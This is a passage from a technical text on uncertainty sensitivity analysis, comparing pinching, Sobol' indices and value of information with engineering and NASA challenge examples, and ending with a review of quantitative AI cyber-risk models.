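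Testing every group becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. With n inputs, there are n single pinches, n(n − 1)/2 pairs and 2ⁿ − 1 groups of any size. The dike's six inputs form 15 pairs and 63 groups. In the NASA contest, teams could choose any four of 17 inputs, which gives 2,380 possible groups. Each group tested requires a full bounding calculation, which may involve thousands of runs of the underlying model.

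Stepwise pinching takes fewer calculations. The analyst pinches each input in turn, keeps the pinch that narrows the bound most, and then tries each remaining input alongside it. Choosing four of 17 inputs this way takes 17 + 16 + 15 + 14 = 62 calculations. The method handles overlap well because the analyst scores each new input by how much further it narrows the bound when added to those already chosen.

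Masking can defeat it, however. Suppose the repair also includes a delivery that takes between 0 and 0.3 days and must arrive before either crew starts. The total time is the delivery time plus the slower crew's time, so the baseline is [0, 1.3]. With the crews pinched to 0.1 and the delivery to 0.15, the results are:

| Pinched inputs | Width left | Percent reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 1.0 | 23% |
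| One crew | 1.2 | 8% |
| Delivery and one crew | 0.9 | 31% |
| Both crews | 0.3 | 77% |

A stepwise search for the best pair would choose the delivery first and end with a 31% reduction, although pinching both crews would achieve 77%.

Working backwards avoids the mistake in this example. The analyst starts with every input pinched, restores the uncertainty of one input at a time, and measures the output's width. Restoring the delivery gives a width of 0.3, while restoring either crew gives 0.9, so the delivery is the best input to leave unstudied. Reducing 17 inputs to four this way takes 143 calculations. An analyst could search in both directions with less than a tenth of the calculations needed to try every group of four. If the two searches choose different inputs, the inputs interact.

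### Sobol' indices

Variance-based methods offer another way to detect interaction. They need a probability distribution for every input, and in their standard form the inputs must be independent. To calculate the first-order Sobol' index of an input X, the analyst fixes X at one value, averages the output Y over all the other inputs, and repeats this for other values of X. The index is the variance of those averages as a share of the total variance:

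first-order index = Var(E[Y | X]) / Var(Y)

This is the average share of the variance that learning X alone would remove. If an input matters only in combination with others, its first-order index misses that effect. The total index includes it:

total index = 1 − Var(E[Y | all inputs except X]) / Var(Y)

The total index of an input X is the average share of the output variance that would remain if X were the only input left unknown. The first-order indices and the shares for each interaction sum to 100%. The total indices can sum to more, because each interaction's share is counted in the total index of every input involved.

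With uniform distributions, the earlier examples give these results for each input:

| Output | Pinch to midpoint | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger of two inputs in [0, 1] | 50% | 40% | 60% |
| Product of three inputs in [0, 2] | 50% | 24% | 43% |
| Product of 20 inputs in [0, 2] | 50% | 0.1% | 25% |

A gap between an input's two indices shows that the input interacts with others. The single pinch gives 50% in every row, so it does not show how much the interaction matters.

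Sobol' indices are uncertain if the input distributions are uncertain. *Global sensitivity analysis in the context of imprecise probabilities (p-boxes)* (Schöbi and Sudret, 2017) defines an interval-valued Sobol' index as the range of the index over all admissible distribution parameters, which is also how Hall's intervals are defined. Its simplest example multiplies two normal inputs, each with a mean between −1 and 1 and a standard deviation between 0.5 and 1. Each input's first-order index lies between 0 and 0.8, and its total index lies between 0.2 and 1.

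The zero arises when the other input has a mean of 0. The product then averages 0 whatever value the first input takes, so learning only the first input's value does not reduce the variance on average. Its total index remains above zero because it still affects how much the product changes with the other input.

Schöbi and Sudret also analysed a spring-mounted mass hit by a pulse of force. Three of its six inputs had uncertain means:

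| Input | First-order index |
|---|---|
| Size of the force | 0.308 to 0.459 |
| Duration of the force | 0.215 to 0.413 |
| Displacement at which one spring yields | 0.220 to 0.307 |

The size of the force always scores higher than the yield displacement, if only just. The duration's interval overlaps both of theirs, so its rank is unsettled. The other three inputs never score above 0.034. As with the range of reductions, overlapping intervals do not prove that two inputs could swap ranks, because their extreme scores may require different parameter values.

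The ranking can reverse. In *Analytical Extraction of Conditional Aleatory Sensitivities Across Epistemic Space*, Zhong, Tan and Fu (2026) study the function X₁² + X₂² + 0.5X₁X₂. X₁ varies uniformly between −a and a, and X₂ between −b and b, where a and b are each known only to lie between 1 and 3. X₁ accounts for about 95% of the variance if a is 3 and b is 1, but X₂ accounts for that share if a is 1 and b is 3.

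Pinching a and b to the same value gives them equal scores because the formula is symmetric in a and b. The scores correctly show that a and b are equally worth studying, but not which of X₁ and X₂ causes more of the real variation.

Calculating the indices for every admissible distribution can take a lot of computation. For a model of groundwater flow through a borehole, a nested simulation at 900 combinations of two parameters would have needed 45 million runs. Zhong and colleagues instead used a polynomial approximation fitted to 5,000 runs.

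### Comparisons on engineering models

Kamariotis, Antinori and colleagues (2019), in *Mixed aleatory-epistemic uncertainty quantification and sensitivity analysis*, applied both pinching and Sobol' indices to a model of the jet engine system that supplies air to cool and seal the turbine. This air does not contribute directly to thrust. Of the model's 63 uncertain inputs, 12 describe conditions that vary between flights and engines, and the other 51 are part dimensions known only to within manufacturing tolerances. The output was the average flow into the system, which ranged from 1.19% to 1.61% of a reference flow.

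They pinched the one dimension they expected to matter most, the effective area of an orifice. Fixing it at its midpoint clearly narrowed the spread of possible output distributions, although they compared the plots by eye and gave no percent reduction. For the Sobol' indices, they assumed a uniform distribution for each of the 51 dimensions and divided up the variance of the average flow. That variance excludes the variation between flights and engines, which they had already averaged over.

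The first-order and total indices were the same, so the dimensions did not interact. Engineers would expect this, since each dimension belongs to a separate flow element. Without interactions, pinching single dimensions would not have hidden any joint effects. The study pinched only one input, so it cannot show whether the two methods agree on a full ranking.

Computing time is a plausible reason for pinching only one input at a time. A nested simulation with 100 samples in each loop took 4.88 hours. At that setting, pinching each of the 51 dimensions in turn would take about ten days, and pinching every pair would take more than eight months.

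Kamariotis and colleagues also calculated indices for the variance of the flow instead of its average, and the ranking barely changed. But in a master's thesis, Kamariotis found completely different rankings for the Ishigami function, a common test case. The analyst therefore has to choose which feature of the output to explain, whichever method they use.

Ochnio and de Angelis made a fuller comparison on their neural network with 16 uncertain parameters. Subinterval sensitivity, their method of averaging the reduction over slices of an input's range, uses this index:

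index = 1 − Σ (slice width × output width for that slice) / (full input width × baseline output width)

They trained the network to imitate a cubic curve, let each parameter vary by 1 in either direction, and calculated both kinds of index at 31 points along the curve. The same three parameters ranked highest on both indices, in the same order. Their highest subinterval indices were 0.54, 0.44 and 0.35, and their highest total Sobol' indices were 0.87, 0.79 and 0.68. Some less important parameters ranked differently on the two indices.

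Sobol' indices separate important inputs from unimportant ones more widely than pinching does, because variance grows with the square of an input's effect. If one of two inputs to a sum contributes twice as much width as the other, it accounts for 67% of the width but 80% of the variance, assuming uniform distributions. For the earlier function f = ab + a²c, pinching a and c to their midpoints reduces the width by 77% and 29%, while their first-order Sobol' indices are 86% and 11%. The two methods can therefore produce the same ranking but lead to different conclusions about whether the second input deserves attention.

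The Sobol' indices and subinterval sensitivities were both zero for the three parameters of an extra unit that never affected the output. Ochnio and de Angelis conclude that Sobol' indices are better for finding the most important input, and that subinterval sensitivity is better for finding inputs that don't matter.

They also report a large saving in computation: 800 evaluations (50 slices for each of 16 parameters) against at least 8,192 for the Sobol' indices. These counts are not comparable, because the 8,192 is the number of samples for each parameter, and each of the 800 evaluations computes a whole output interval rather than one value. Run times are a fairer comparison, at about 300 seconds for pinching and 600 for the Sobol' indices.

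The saving also requires access to the formula, so that interval arithmetic can bound each output exactly. Sampling the intervals instead produces the false positives described earlier. Total Sobol' indices need only ordinary model runs, so they are better suited to a black-box model with many inputs.

### The argument over variance

The case for decomposing variance rests on the claim that probability can describe ignorance as well as real variation. *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* states that there is no reason it cannot, and that most other researchers agree. An analyst who accepts this can assign a distribution to each poorly known input, and the decomposition then accounts for all the variance, including the part due to interactions. It also averages over every value an input might take, so the ranking does not depend on one pinch target. Kamariotis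 and colleagues say that pinching scores, by comparison, "lack a clear interpretation".

Variance-based methods can also require little computation. Schöbi and Sudret calculated interval-valued indices for seven uncertain loads on a truss from only 100 runs of a structural model.

Ferson and Tucker reject the belief that all uncertainty divides into shares as variance does, though they accept using variance where it suits the problem. They call this belief the "anova myth", after analysis of variance. They dispute Andres's argument that at most ten inputs can be influential, if an influential input is one that contributes at least 10% of the uncertainty. Their example of a product is a counterexample, because every input scores 50% however many there are. They compare this to the United States Senate, where any of the hundred members can hold up a bill with a filibuster. They accept that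 only a few inputs matter in many real analyses, but an analyst cannot assume this in advance.

Even when variance is the measure, Andres's limit can fail for total indices. It holds for first-order indices because they cannot sum to more than 100%. In the product of 20 inputs, each input has a total index of 25%, so all 20 would count as influential. Each has a first-order index of only 0.1%, so an analyst relying on first-order indices would drop them all.

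The choice of distributions is a more serious difficulty. *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty* (2018) cites earlier work in which changing the input distributions changed the order of the indices. *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to marginal distribution uncertainty* (2018) suggests giving each input a wide distribution with more probability near the best estimate, calculating the indices, and then testing how much they change when the distributions change. If this shows that the ranking is fragile, the analyst still needs a reason to prefer one set of distributions.

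Variance also measures only the spread of an output, so it can miss changes in the tails. *Hybrid Uncertainty Sensitivity Analysis Based on the HSIC for High-Dimensional Responses* avoids this with an index that can detect any statistical dependence between an input and the output. Like variance shares, its shares sum to 100%, and they separate the effects of ignorance, real variation and interactions between the two. This method also needs a distribution for each unknown parameter.

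Much of the disagreement disappears once the analyst decides which question to ask:

| Method | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Single pinch | How much would the bound narrow if a study settled only this input, at this value? |
| Joint pinch | How much would it narrow if studies settled all of these inputs? |
| Restoring one input after pinching all | How wide would the bound be if only this input stayed uncertain? |
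| First-order Sobol' index | What share of the variance would learning this input remove, on average? |
| Total Sobol' index | What share would remain, on average, if this were the only unknown input? |
| Interval-valued Sobol' index | How far does an input's share of the variance depend on unknown distribution parameters? |

None of these methods is designed to show which combination of inputs produces a particular outcome, such as which loads and weather would make a structure collapse. Ferson and Tucker recommend sampling-based methods for that, because an analyst can look up the input values that produced each bad result.

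Pinching suits a decision that depends on the ends of a risk bound, especially when nobody can justify distributions for the inputs. Sobol' indices can still help plan the pinches. If an input's total index is well above its first-order index under rough uniform distributions, the analyst should pinch it jointly with others before giving it a low rank. Masking may occur only at certain input values, and the indices can miss it because they are averages. The analyst should therefore jointly pinch any group of inputs that feeds a maximum or minimum in the formula, regardless of the indices.

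## Turning the ranking into a research plan

A pinching score estimates how much a risk bound would narrow if someone learned more about an input. It doesn't account for what studying that input would cost, whether the study is feasible, or whether anyone would act differently afterwards. The input with the largest reduction may therefore be the wrong one to study first.

### Cost and feasibility

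The model factor M ranked first for the dike, both by breadth and by failure probability. But learning M takes experiments with breaking waves, and learning the distribution of wave heights takes years of records. A small crew could survey the thickness, density and slope of the blocks, which all ranked lower, in days. With invented costs, the choice might look like this:

| Study | Cost | Time | Highest failure probability if the study finds central values |
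|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments on M | €900,000 | 2 years | 0.00006 |
| Record of wave heights | €300,000 | 10 years | 0.005 |
| Survey of the blocks | €40,000 | 2 weeks | 0.010 |

The probabilities come from the dike formula, with every unstudied input at its least favourable value. The baseline is 0.043.

An owner who can tolerate a failure probability of 0.02 should start with the survey. It might be enough by itself and costs less than a twentieth as much as the experiments. If the blocks turn out to be as thin, light and steep as the ranges allow, the highest probability stays at 0.043. The owner would have lost two weeks but could still commission the experiments.

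Dividing each reduction by its cost also puts the survey first, but that ratio can mislead when there is a target to meet. If the owner can tolerate only 0.001, the survey alone can't reach the target. Only the experiments could do so on their own. The survey and the wave record together would just reach it, at about 0.0009, after ten years.

Real experiments would not determine M exactly, but they may not need to. Halving the range of M around its centre would reduce the highest failure probability to about 0.0015, which is lower than a complete wave record would achieve.

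### Working back from an acceptable bound

*Targeted Reduction of p-Boxes in Risk Assessments* (2021) reverses the usual order. The analyst starts with the widest interval of failure probabilities that would still support a decision, then calculates how much the input p-boxes must shrink to produce that interval.

The earlier beam example shows how this works. The load has a mean between 0 and 0.5 and a standard deviation between 1 and 1.5, and the probability that it exceeds 4 lies between 0.00003 and 0.0098. Suppose the decision maker needs an interval no wider than 0.005, and that studies narrow each range around its centre:

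| What the research covers | Narrowing required |
|---|---|
| Standard deviation only | 53%, to between 1.13 and 1.37 |
| Both, by the same proportion | 39% each |
| Mean only | Not achievable, since even an exact mean of 0.25 leaves a width of 0.006 |

An engineer can ask a laboratory to quote a price for meeting a requirement like this, which isn't possible with only the percent reduction from a complete pinch. The calculation also shows early on which plans can't work, such as studying only the mean.

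Many combinations of narrowed inputs would meet the target. They form an excursion set, the region where a function (here, the width of the output interval) stays below a threshold. Each combination needs a full bounding calculation, so testing them all is impractical for a slow model. *Targeted Reduction of p-Boxes in Risk Assessments* uses a Gaussian process, a statistical approximation that predicts the width for untried combinations, with an error estimate for each prediction. The analyst uses these results to choose which combination to calculate next. In two test cases, a dike and a building frame under sideways loads, a few tens of full calculations were enough.

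### Narrowing a bound without settling the decision

Meeting a target width doesn't always settle a decision that depends on a limit. Narrowing the standard deviation by 53% leaves a bound of about 0.0002 to 0.0052. That meets the target width of 0.005, but an owner whose limit is also 0.005 still can't call the beam safe.

The same problem affects percent reductions. Suppose a risk lies between 0.001 and 0.05 and the limit is 0.01. Three pinches give these results:

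| Bound after the pinch | Reduction in width | Reduction in log width | Is the decision settled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.011 to 0.03 | 61% | 74% | Yes, the risk is too high |
| 0.002 to 0.02 | 63% | 41% | No |
| 0.009 to 0.02 | 78% | 80% | No |

Only the pinch that reduces the bound's width the least determines whether the risk exceeds the limit. Ranking by log width doesn't help, because the third pinch scores highest on both measures and still leaves the limit inside the bound.

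A more useful calculation finds which values of an input would settle the decision. With a limit of 0.005, learning the standard deviation would show that the beam is safe if the value is 1.36 or less, which covers 72% of its range. Learning the mean would show this only if the value is below 0.14, which covers 27% of its range. Neither study could show that the beam is unsafe. These percentages are shares of a range, not probabilities, because nobody has said how likely each value is.

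The analyst should also compare the baseline with the limit before pinching any inputs. If the limit for the beam were 0.02, the baseline would already show that the beam is safe. Pinching would still rank the inputs, but no study would be needed to decide whether the beam is safe.

### What a study is worth

Value of information is the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before making it. For perfect information, which reveals the true state of the world, it is

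value = E[benefit of the best action in the true state] − highest E[benefit] of any action chosen now

where E is an average over the possible states, weighted by their probabilities. Similar formulas cover learning one input exactly, or seeing the data from one proposed study. Subtracting the study's cost gives its net value.

These formulas require a single probability distribution, but an analyst with p-boxes has a set of them. Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, offers two ways to work with such a set. One calculates the ordinary value of information under every distribution in the set and reports the lowest and highest values. The other fixes a rule for choosing actions when the probabilities are uncertain and measures how much the information improves the result under that rule.

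A small example shows that the two can disagree. There are two states and two actions:

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Action A | +1 | −1 |
| Action B | −1 | +1 |

Let x be the probability of state 1. Someone who must act now can expect |2x − 1| from the better action, while someone who knows the state always gets 1. The ordinary value of information is therefore 1 − |2x − 1|. It is 1 if x is one half, and 0 if x is 0 or 1, because the state is certain. If we know nothing about x, this value can be anywhere in [0, 1].

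A cautious rule called Γ-maximin (gamma-maximin) chooses the action whose worst expected benefit is highest. Action A's expected benefit is −1 if x is 0, and action B's is −1 if x is 1, so the best guarantee without knowing the state is −1. Knowing the state raises the guarantee to +1. The value of knowing the state under this rule is therefore 2, twice the top of the ordinary range.

The rule counts the worst case for each action separately, although no single x makes both actions bad. If the decision maker could toss a fair coin to choose between them, the expected benefit would be 0 for every x, and the value of information would fall to 1. Iskandar excludes coin tosses because health services often cannot assign treatments that way.

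The rule-based value can also be at the bottom of the ordinary range. Suppose the limit of 0.01 in the earlier example comes from deciding whether to reinforce a structure. Reinforcing it costs 1 unit and removes the risk, while a failure costs 100 units. Without reinforcement, the expected cost is between 0.1 and 5 units. A cautious owner reinforces now, which guarantees a cost of 1. Learning the exact risk can't improve that guarantee, because the risk might be above 0.01 and the owner would then reinforce anyway, so the rule-based value is 0.

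The ordinary value in this example ranges from 0 to 0.73 units. It is highest when the owner assigns an 18% chance to a risk of 0.05 and an 82% chance to a risk of 0.001, which makes the two actions equally good. So no study of the risk can be worth more than 73% of the price of reinforcement, whatever probabilities the owner assigns. The pinch to [0.011, 0.03] settled the question of safety, but it would only confirm the decision a cautious owner had already made.

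### A medical case

Iskandar applied both methods to a model of chemotherapy side effects. The choice was between standard care and a more expensive treatment that makes patients less likely to need hospital care. Iskandar valued a quality-adjusted life year at £20,000. Three ways of combining the evidence on the treatment's effect, two sources for the baseline risk and two for hospital mortality gave 12 probability distributions. The set contained these 12 and every weighted blend of them.

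Under the reference distribution, the new treatment was better by about £150 per patient, and perfect information was worth £329. Almost all of this value came from uncertainty about the treatment's effect. Over the whole set, the ordinary value of perfect information ranged from £84 to £514, and the rule-based value was about £189. Which treatment was better also varied within the set, so the evidence did not settle which one to use.

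Whether further research is worthwhile depends on the value it would have to exceed:

| Minimum value to justify research, per patient | Reference distribution only | Whole set |
|---|---|---|
| £50 | Worthwhile | Worthwhile under every distribution |
| £250 | Worthwhile | Depends on the distribution |
| £800 | Not worthwhile | Not worthwhile under any distribution |

At £250, an analyst who used only the reference distribution would recommend research without noticing that other defensible distributions oppose it.

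The upper end of £514 depends on accepting the blends. It comes from a blend of two distributions that makes the two treatments equally good. The highest value for any one of the 12 original distributions is £349. For perfect information, the lowest value always occurs at one of the original distributions, and a linear program finds the highest.

Neither shortcut is generally available for learning a single input, which is the case closest to pinching. In one of Iskandar's examples, the information is worth 0 under each of two distributions but 0.36 under a blend of them. So the analyst also has to search the blends, and an incomplete search makes the range too narrow.

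### What value of information demands

Pinching needs a model, its uncertain inputs and a measure of output uncertainty. Value of information also needs:

- a list of the actions available
- the benefit or loss from each action in every state of the world
- probabilities, or a set of them, for what the study might find
- a rule for choosing an action when the probabilities are uncertain, if the analyst wants a single value

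The losses are often the hardest part, because the people affected may disagree about how bad a failure would be. The analyst must also compare the actions within each state to find the best one, and separate p-boxes for each action's benefit don't show how the actions perform in the same state.

If nobody can agree on the losses, an analyst can still use just the risk bound and the limit to find which input values would bring the risk to one side of that limit. This identifies studies that could never settle whether the risk exceeds the limit, but it doesn't show whether a study is worth its cost.

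Some engineers use the term "value of information" differently. In *From inference to design*, Gray, Wimbush and colleagues (2021) use it for the percent reduction from a pinch, although the formula includes no actions or losses.

### The 2019 NASA challenge

Few published cases show what happened after a team chose which inputs to study. NASA's challenges are an exception because the organisers supplied the information teams requested. The 2019 challenge, which followed the 17-input contest described earlier, modelled a controlled aerospace system with five varying inputs and four unknown constants, e1 to e4, each between 0 and 2. Teams received 100 recorded responses of one subsystem. They could then ask NASA to raise the lower bound or reduce the upper bound of a constant, up to four times in all.

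Pedroni (2022), in *Computational Methods for the Robust Optimization of the Design*, first used the recorded responses to narrow the ranges of e1, e2 and e3, while e4 kept its full range. Pedroni then calculated an average pinching score for each constant by fixing it at 20 evenly spaced values and averaging the reduction in the spread of the simulated responses. The scores were 10% for e2, 2% for e3, 1% for e1 and almost zero for e4. e2 and e3 also ranked highest on a second index, which was based on how well the model predicted the recorded responses.

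NASA's answers narrowed the range of e2 by a third and the range of e3 by about two thirds. The model's prediction error then fell by 5%. This is roughly the improvement to expect from the small scores, though prediction error and spread are different measures.

In the next round, Pedroni asked for lower upper bounds on e1 and e2. The team also received 100 recorded responses of the whole system. The table gives the failure probabilities before and after this round:

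| Design and requirement | Before | After | Reduction in width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original design, any requirement | 0.138 to 0.332 | 0.258 to 0.295 | 81% |
| Original design, energy use | 0.055 to 0.083 | 0.122 to 0.139 | 39% |
| Improved design, any requirement | 0.016 to 0.063 | 0.049 to 0.082 | 30% |

For the original design, Pedroni had predicted that fixing e2 would narrow the bound on any failure by 61% on average and fixing e1 would narrow it by 47%. The actual reduction was larger than either, but it also reflects the new data and a refitted distribution for the varying inputs, so it is not a clean test of the scores.

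Redesigning the controller lowered the highest failure probability more than research did. The redesign cut it from 0.332 to 0.063 before the second round of information arrived.

The ranking changed as the work went on. These are Pedroni's average reductions in the width of the bound on any failure:

| Constant | Original design, before the second round | Improved design, before the second round | Final design, after the second round |
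|---|---|---|---|
| e1 | 47% | 35% | 15% |
| e2 | 61% | 36% | 5% |
| e3 | 27% | 32% | 45% |
| e4 | 8% | 13% | 37% |

By the end, e2 had dropped from first place to last and e4 had risen from last to second. Analysts should expect such changes, because a good study leaves little more to learn about its input. A research plan that commits the whole budget based on the first ranking misses these changes, so it is better to fund one study, update the inputs and rank them again.

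Gray and colleagues scored each of the eight possible requests by halving the constant's range and measuring how much the area of the output p-boxes shrank. Reducing the upper bound of e2 scored 14.1%, reducing that of e3 13.8%, and raising the lower bound of e2 13.5%. A variance-based analysis also ranked e2 first. The team made one request at this stage and saved three for later, when reducing the upper bound of e1 scored highest.

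The later requests and new data lowered the upper failure bound from 0.99 to 0.70 for the original design and from 0.985 to 0.075 for the team's final design. The lower bound stayed at zero for both. How much a study helps can therefore depend on which design the owner intends to build, so a ranking made for one design may not suit another.

Neither team published a forecast of how much its chosen requests would narrow the failure bound and then tested that forecast with everything else unchanged. So the challenge shows that pinching can guide real choices, but not how accurate its percentages are.

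### The 2025 challenge

NASA and DNV, a risk management company, changed the task in 2025. *Sampling-Based Possibility Theory for Engineering Analysis Under Uncertainty*, by Könecke, Schneider and Hanss (2025), describes the rules. The model had two varying inputs, three unknown constants between 0 and 1, and three control settings. Teams received 100 recorded responses and could request up to ten more sets at control settings of their choice. They could no longer ask for a better description of an input, so they had to work out which experiments would provide one, as teams with real research budgets usually must.

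The teams chose their experiments in different ways:

- Rocchetta, Nespoli and colleagues (2025), in *An Integrated Uncertainty Quantification and Optimization for solving the 2025 NASA-DNV Challenge*, combined the expected information gain from each experiment with the predicted performance of the system at those settings.
- Könecke and colleagues chose settings by hand where their approximate model was most uncertain or predicted the best designs.
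- Saha, Baker and Stein (2025), in *Bayesian Uncertainty Modeling and Risk-Aware Optimization for Unknown Systems*, spaced their experiments along two diagonals of the control space, without using an index.

Two of the teams reported these ranges for the unknown constants:

| Constant | Rocchetta and colleagues, after seven experiments | Saha and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.221 to 0.377 | 0.482 to 0.634 |
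| Second | 0.478 to 0.639 | 0.508 to 0.691 |
| Third | 0.007 to 0.630 | 0.528 to 0.693 |

Both teams narrowed the range of the first constant by about 85%, so scoring the teams by percent reduction would rate them nearly equally. But their ranges do not overlap, so at least one range is wrong. Könecke and colleagues found a best-fitting value of 0.30 for this constant, which agrees with the lower range.

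The range from Rocchetta and colleagues also depends on how closely they required the simulations to match the data. With a tolerance ten times looser, it runs from 0.084 to 0.650 and includes all of the other team's range. With very strict tolerances, no values remained. They suggest that the simulator they ran may have differed from the organisers' system. Some observed average performances also fell outside their predicted bounds.

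### When the answer falls outside the assumed range

The clearest surprise of the 2019 challenge was e1. After calibration, Pedroni put it between 0 and 0.372. NASA's answer was between 0.524 and 0.924, with no overlap. The failure probabilities changed as a result. For energy use in the original design, the old bound ended at 0.083 and the new one began at 0.122.

A pinched bound is guaranteed to stay inside the baseline only if the replacement is consistent with the original input. NASA's answer was consistent with the range it had originally supplied, 0 to 2, but not with the much narrower range Pedroni had inferred from the data. That narrower range was part of a 99% confidence region, but the calculation fitted one distribution to the varying inputs and then treated it as correct. Pedroni had warned that if this distribution was wrong, the method might focus on the wrong values of the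 constants.

The refitted model's results supported that concern, as its prediction error for the whole system fell by 8% but its error for the original subsystem data rose by 13%. Pedroni suggests that the chosen family of distributions could not represent how the varying inputs depend on one another, or that the simulator did not match the real system.

An analyst who gets such a result should rebuild the baseline and the ranking rather than replace one range and continue, because the same calibration produced the ranges for the other inputs, and they are now doubtful too. The analyst should not keep only the overlap between the old and new ranges, because there may be none. It also helps to report where the bound moved, because a 39% reduction in width looks like progress even when the new bound lies entirely above the old one.

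### When new evidence widens a bound

New evidence can also widen a bound when every assumption is correct, an effect called dilation. Suppose a pump has exactly a 10% chance of failing on any given day, and a warning light is lit on exactly half of all days. Nobody knows how the light relates to failures. It might be lit on every day the pump will fail and on some other days, only on days when the pump won't fail, or at random.

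Let q be the probability that the light comes on and the pump fails on the same day, which can be anything from 0 to 0.1. If the light comes on, the chance of failure is q / 0.5. If it stays off, the chance is (0.1 − q) / 0.5. Both can be anywhere from 0 to 0.2, so the analyst starts with a precise 10% and ends with a wider bound whether or not the light comes on.

This is consistent with the rule that a pinch cannot widen a bound, because a pinch removes some of the admissible distributions while the question stays the same. Seeing the light removes no distributions and changes the question from how often the pump fails to how often it fails on days like this one. For any single value of q, the failure rates on the two kinds of day still average 10%.

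Percent reductions can't reveal dilation, because an exact pinch never gives a negative reduction. To check for it, the analyst has to calculate the bound for each possible result of the study. If every result widens the bound, it makes sense to study the dependence first. For the pump, that means recording the light and the failures together for long enough to estimate q.

Dilation can harm a decision when the decision maker can't ignore the evidence. Iskandar gives an example in which a signal and a hidden state either always match or never match, and nobody knows which. Doing nothing earns 0. Acting earns 1 if the signal and state match and loses 1 if they don't. A cautious decision maker does nothing, which guarantees 0. Someone forced to act on one signal and do nothing on the other could lose 0.5 on average, so the free signal has a value of −0.5. If the decision maker may ignore the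 signal, its value is 0.

Iskandar proves that under the cautious rule, information never has a negative value before its cost is subtracted, provided the decision maker can commit in advance to ignoring it. This guarantee does not hold if the plan requires a response to every result, such as shutting down the pump whenever the light comes on.

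## Ranking capability and propensity uncertainties in an AI risk model

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a pinching analysis of AI risk. Several groups have built quantitative AI risk models, and some have ranked their models' inputs by other methods.

The closest thing to a proposal is one sentence in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), from the research organisation SaferAI. It suggests a sensitivity analysis to find the parameter whose uncertainty most affects the upper limit of the risk. The paper accepts that Dempster-Shafer structures represent ignorance cleanly, but rejects them because they can take a lot of computation. It instead uses Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked events in which each event's probability depends on the events that feed into it. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) also proposes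 Bayesian networks, to detect when AI cyber risk is approaching a threshold.

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) recommends Dempster-Shafer methods for AI risk, though Lohn had not yet seen anyone try them. Lohn's illustration is a die with three visible sides, one with a star and two blank, so the chance of rolling a star is between 1/6 and 4/6. Looking at one more side would narrow that gap from 3/6 to 2/6, a 33% reduction whatever the side shows. Lohn does not work out the effect of looking at another side, but the brief does show why analysts need to ask experts for bounds directly. An expert's 25% estimate of the chance of catastrophe could rest on a great deal of evidence or almost none.

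Two other projects rank inputs to guide research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses Sobol' indices to find which of six inputs most affect whether AI progress accelerates explosively. *Automated Causal Graph Extraction and Value-of-Information Prioritization for AI Biorisk Modelling* (Marx, 2026) ranks the events in a biological risk model by the value of learning each one's probability. A language model supplied both the events and the probabilities, and Marx advises against basing decisions on the results.

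### SaferAI's models of cyber attacks

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each one estimates the damage per year as

number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success

The probability of success is itself a product, because an attack has to get through several steps, such as gaining access to a network and then moving inside it. Experts estimate the chance of success at each step given success at the step before, so the steps don't have to be independent.

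Two benchmarks represent AI capability in the models, one of 40 hacking exercises and one of 40 real software vulnerabilities. An expert might estimate the chance that a criminal group gets through a step with the help of an AI system that can solve tasks up to a certain difficulty. Murray and colleagues compare three levels of AI: none, the best available in October 2025, and a hypothetical system that can reliably do every task in both benchmarks.

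Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached took part, and they worked on only one model, which covers ransomware attacks on small businesses. Each expert had to estimate the model's ten factors at five difficulty levels, making 50 estimates in all. Each estimate consisted of a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between those two values. The experts then discussed their answers and estimated again. According to SaferAI's summary of the project, *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, this took eight weeks and cost $10,000.

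For the other eight models, Murray and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts with different backgrounds. On the ransomware model, which had both human and simulated estimates, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Comparisons across the nine models therefore depend heavily on how well a language model can estimate these quantities.

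Murray and colleagues used the Borgonovo measure to try to find which of the four factors contributes most to the uncertainty. Here, it measures how far the distribution of total damage shifts when one factor is fixed. They found that no single factor was enough to explain the distribution, and concluded that all four contribute similarly. That conclusion doesn't follow, because a factor can fall short of explaining everything and still matter several times as much as any other.

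This result is also hard to read as a ranking because each run of the simulation takes all its inputs from one expert. If experts who expect many attackers also expect heavy damage, fixing the number of attackers at a high value makes heavy damage more likely. The measure for the number of attackers then includes some of the uncertainty about damage. Pinching that number would instead leave the other factors at their full ranges.

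A second analysis divides the increase in damage caused by AI among the model's factors. Because the model multiplies these factors, each one's share is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio by which it increases. For example, if AI doubled the number of attackers and quadrupled the probability of success, their shares would be one third and two thirds. Log width divides up a product in the same way, but it measures uncertainty. A factor that AI was certain to increase tenfold would get a large share of the extra damage even if there were nothing left to learn about it. Across the nine models, the factor with the largest share varied, but it was never the number of attempts per attacker.

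The experts' disagreements may be a better guide to what needs study. Their estimates varied much more for quantities than for probabilities, which cannot exceed 1. Their lowest and highest plausible values could also serve as inputs for pinching, but only as confidence intervals, not firm limits.

### Models that include willingness or motive

An AI system's capability is what it can do when it tries or is asked to, and its propensity is how often it does a given thing in a given setting. SaferAI's cyber models concern misuse, so they leave out the AI system's own propensity and instead include how many people want to attack and how often they try.

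Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, treat attackers' willingness, their capability and the damage they could do as separate inputs. They surveyed 17 to 21 cybersecurity experts and skilled forecasters in each round. Respondents considered a future in which AI lets a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop an exceptionally powerful exploit within three months. The model implies that this would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major worm.

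Respondents mostly agreed on the order of magnitude of the risk but disagreed about how willing states would be to release a worm and how capable mid-level attackers are. Halstead and Righetti name these disagreements as research priorities. Pinching could test whether they should be, because a wide disagreement about one input may have little effect on the total risk estimate.

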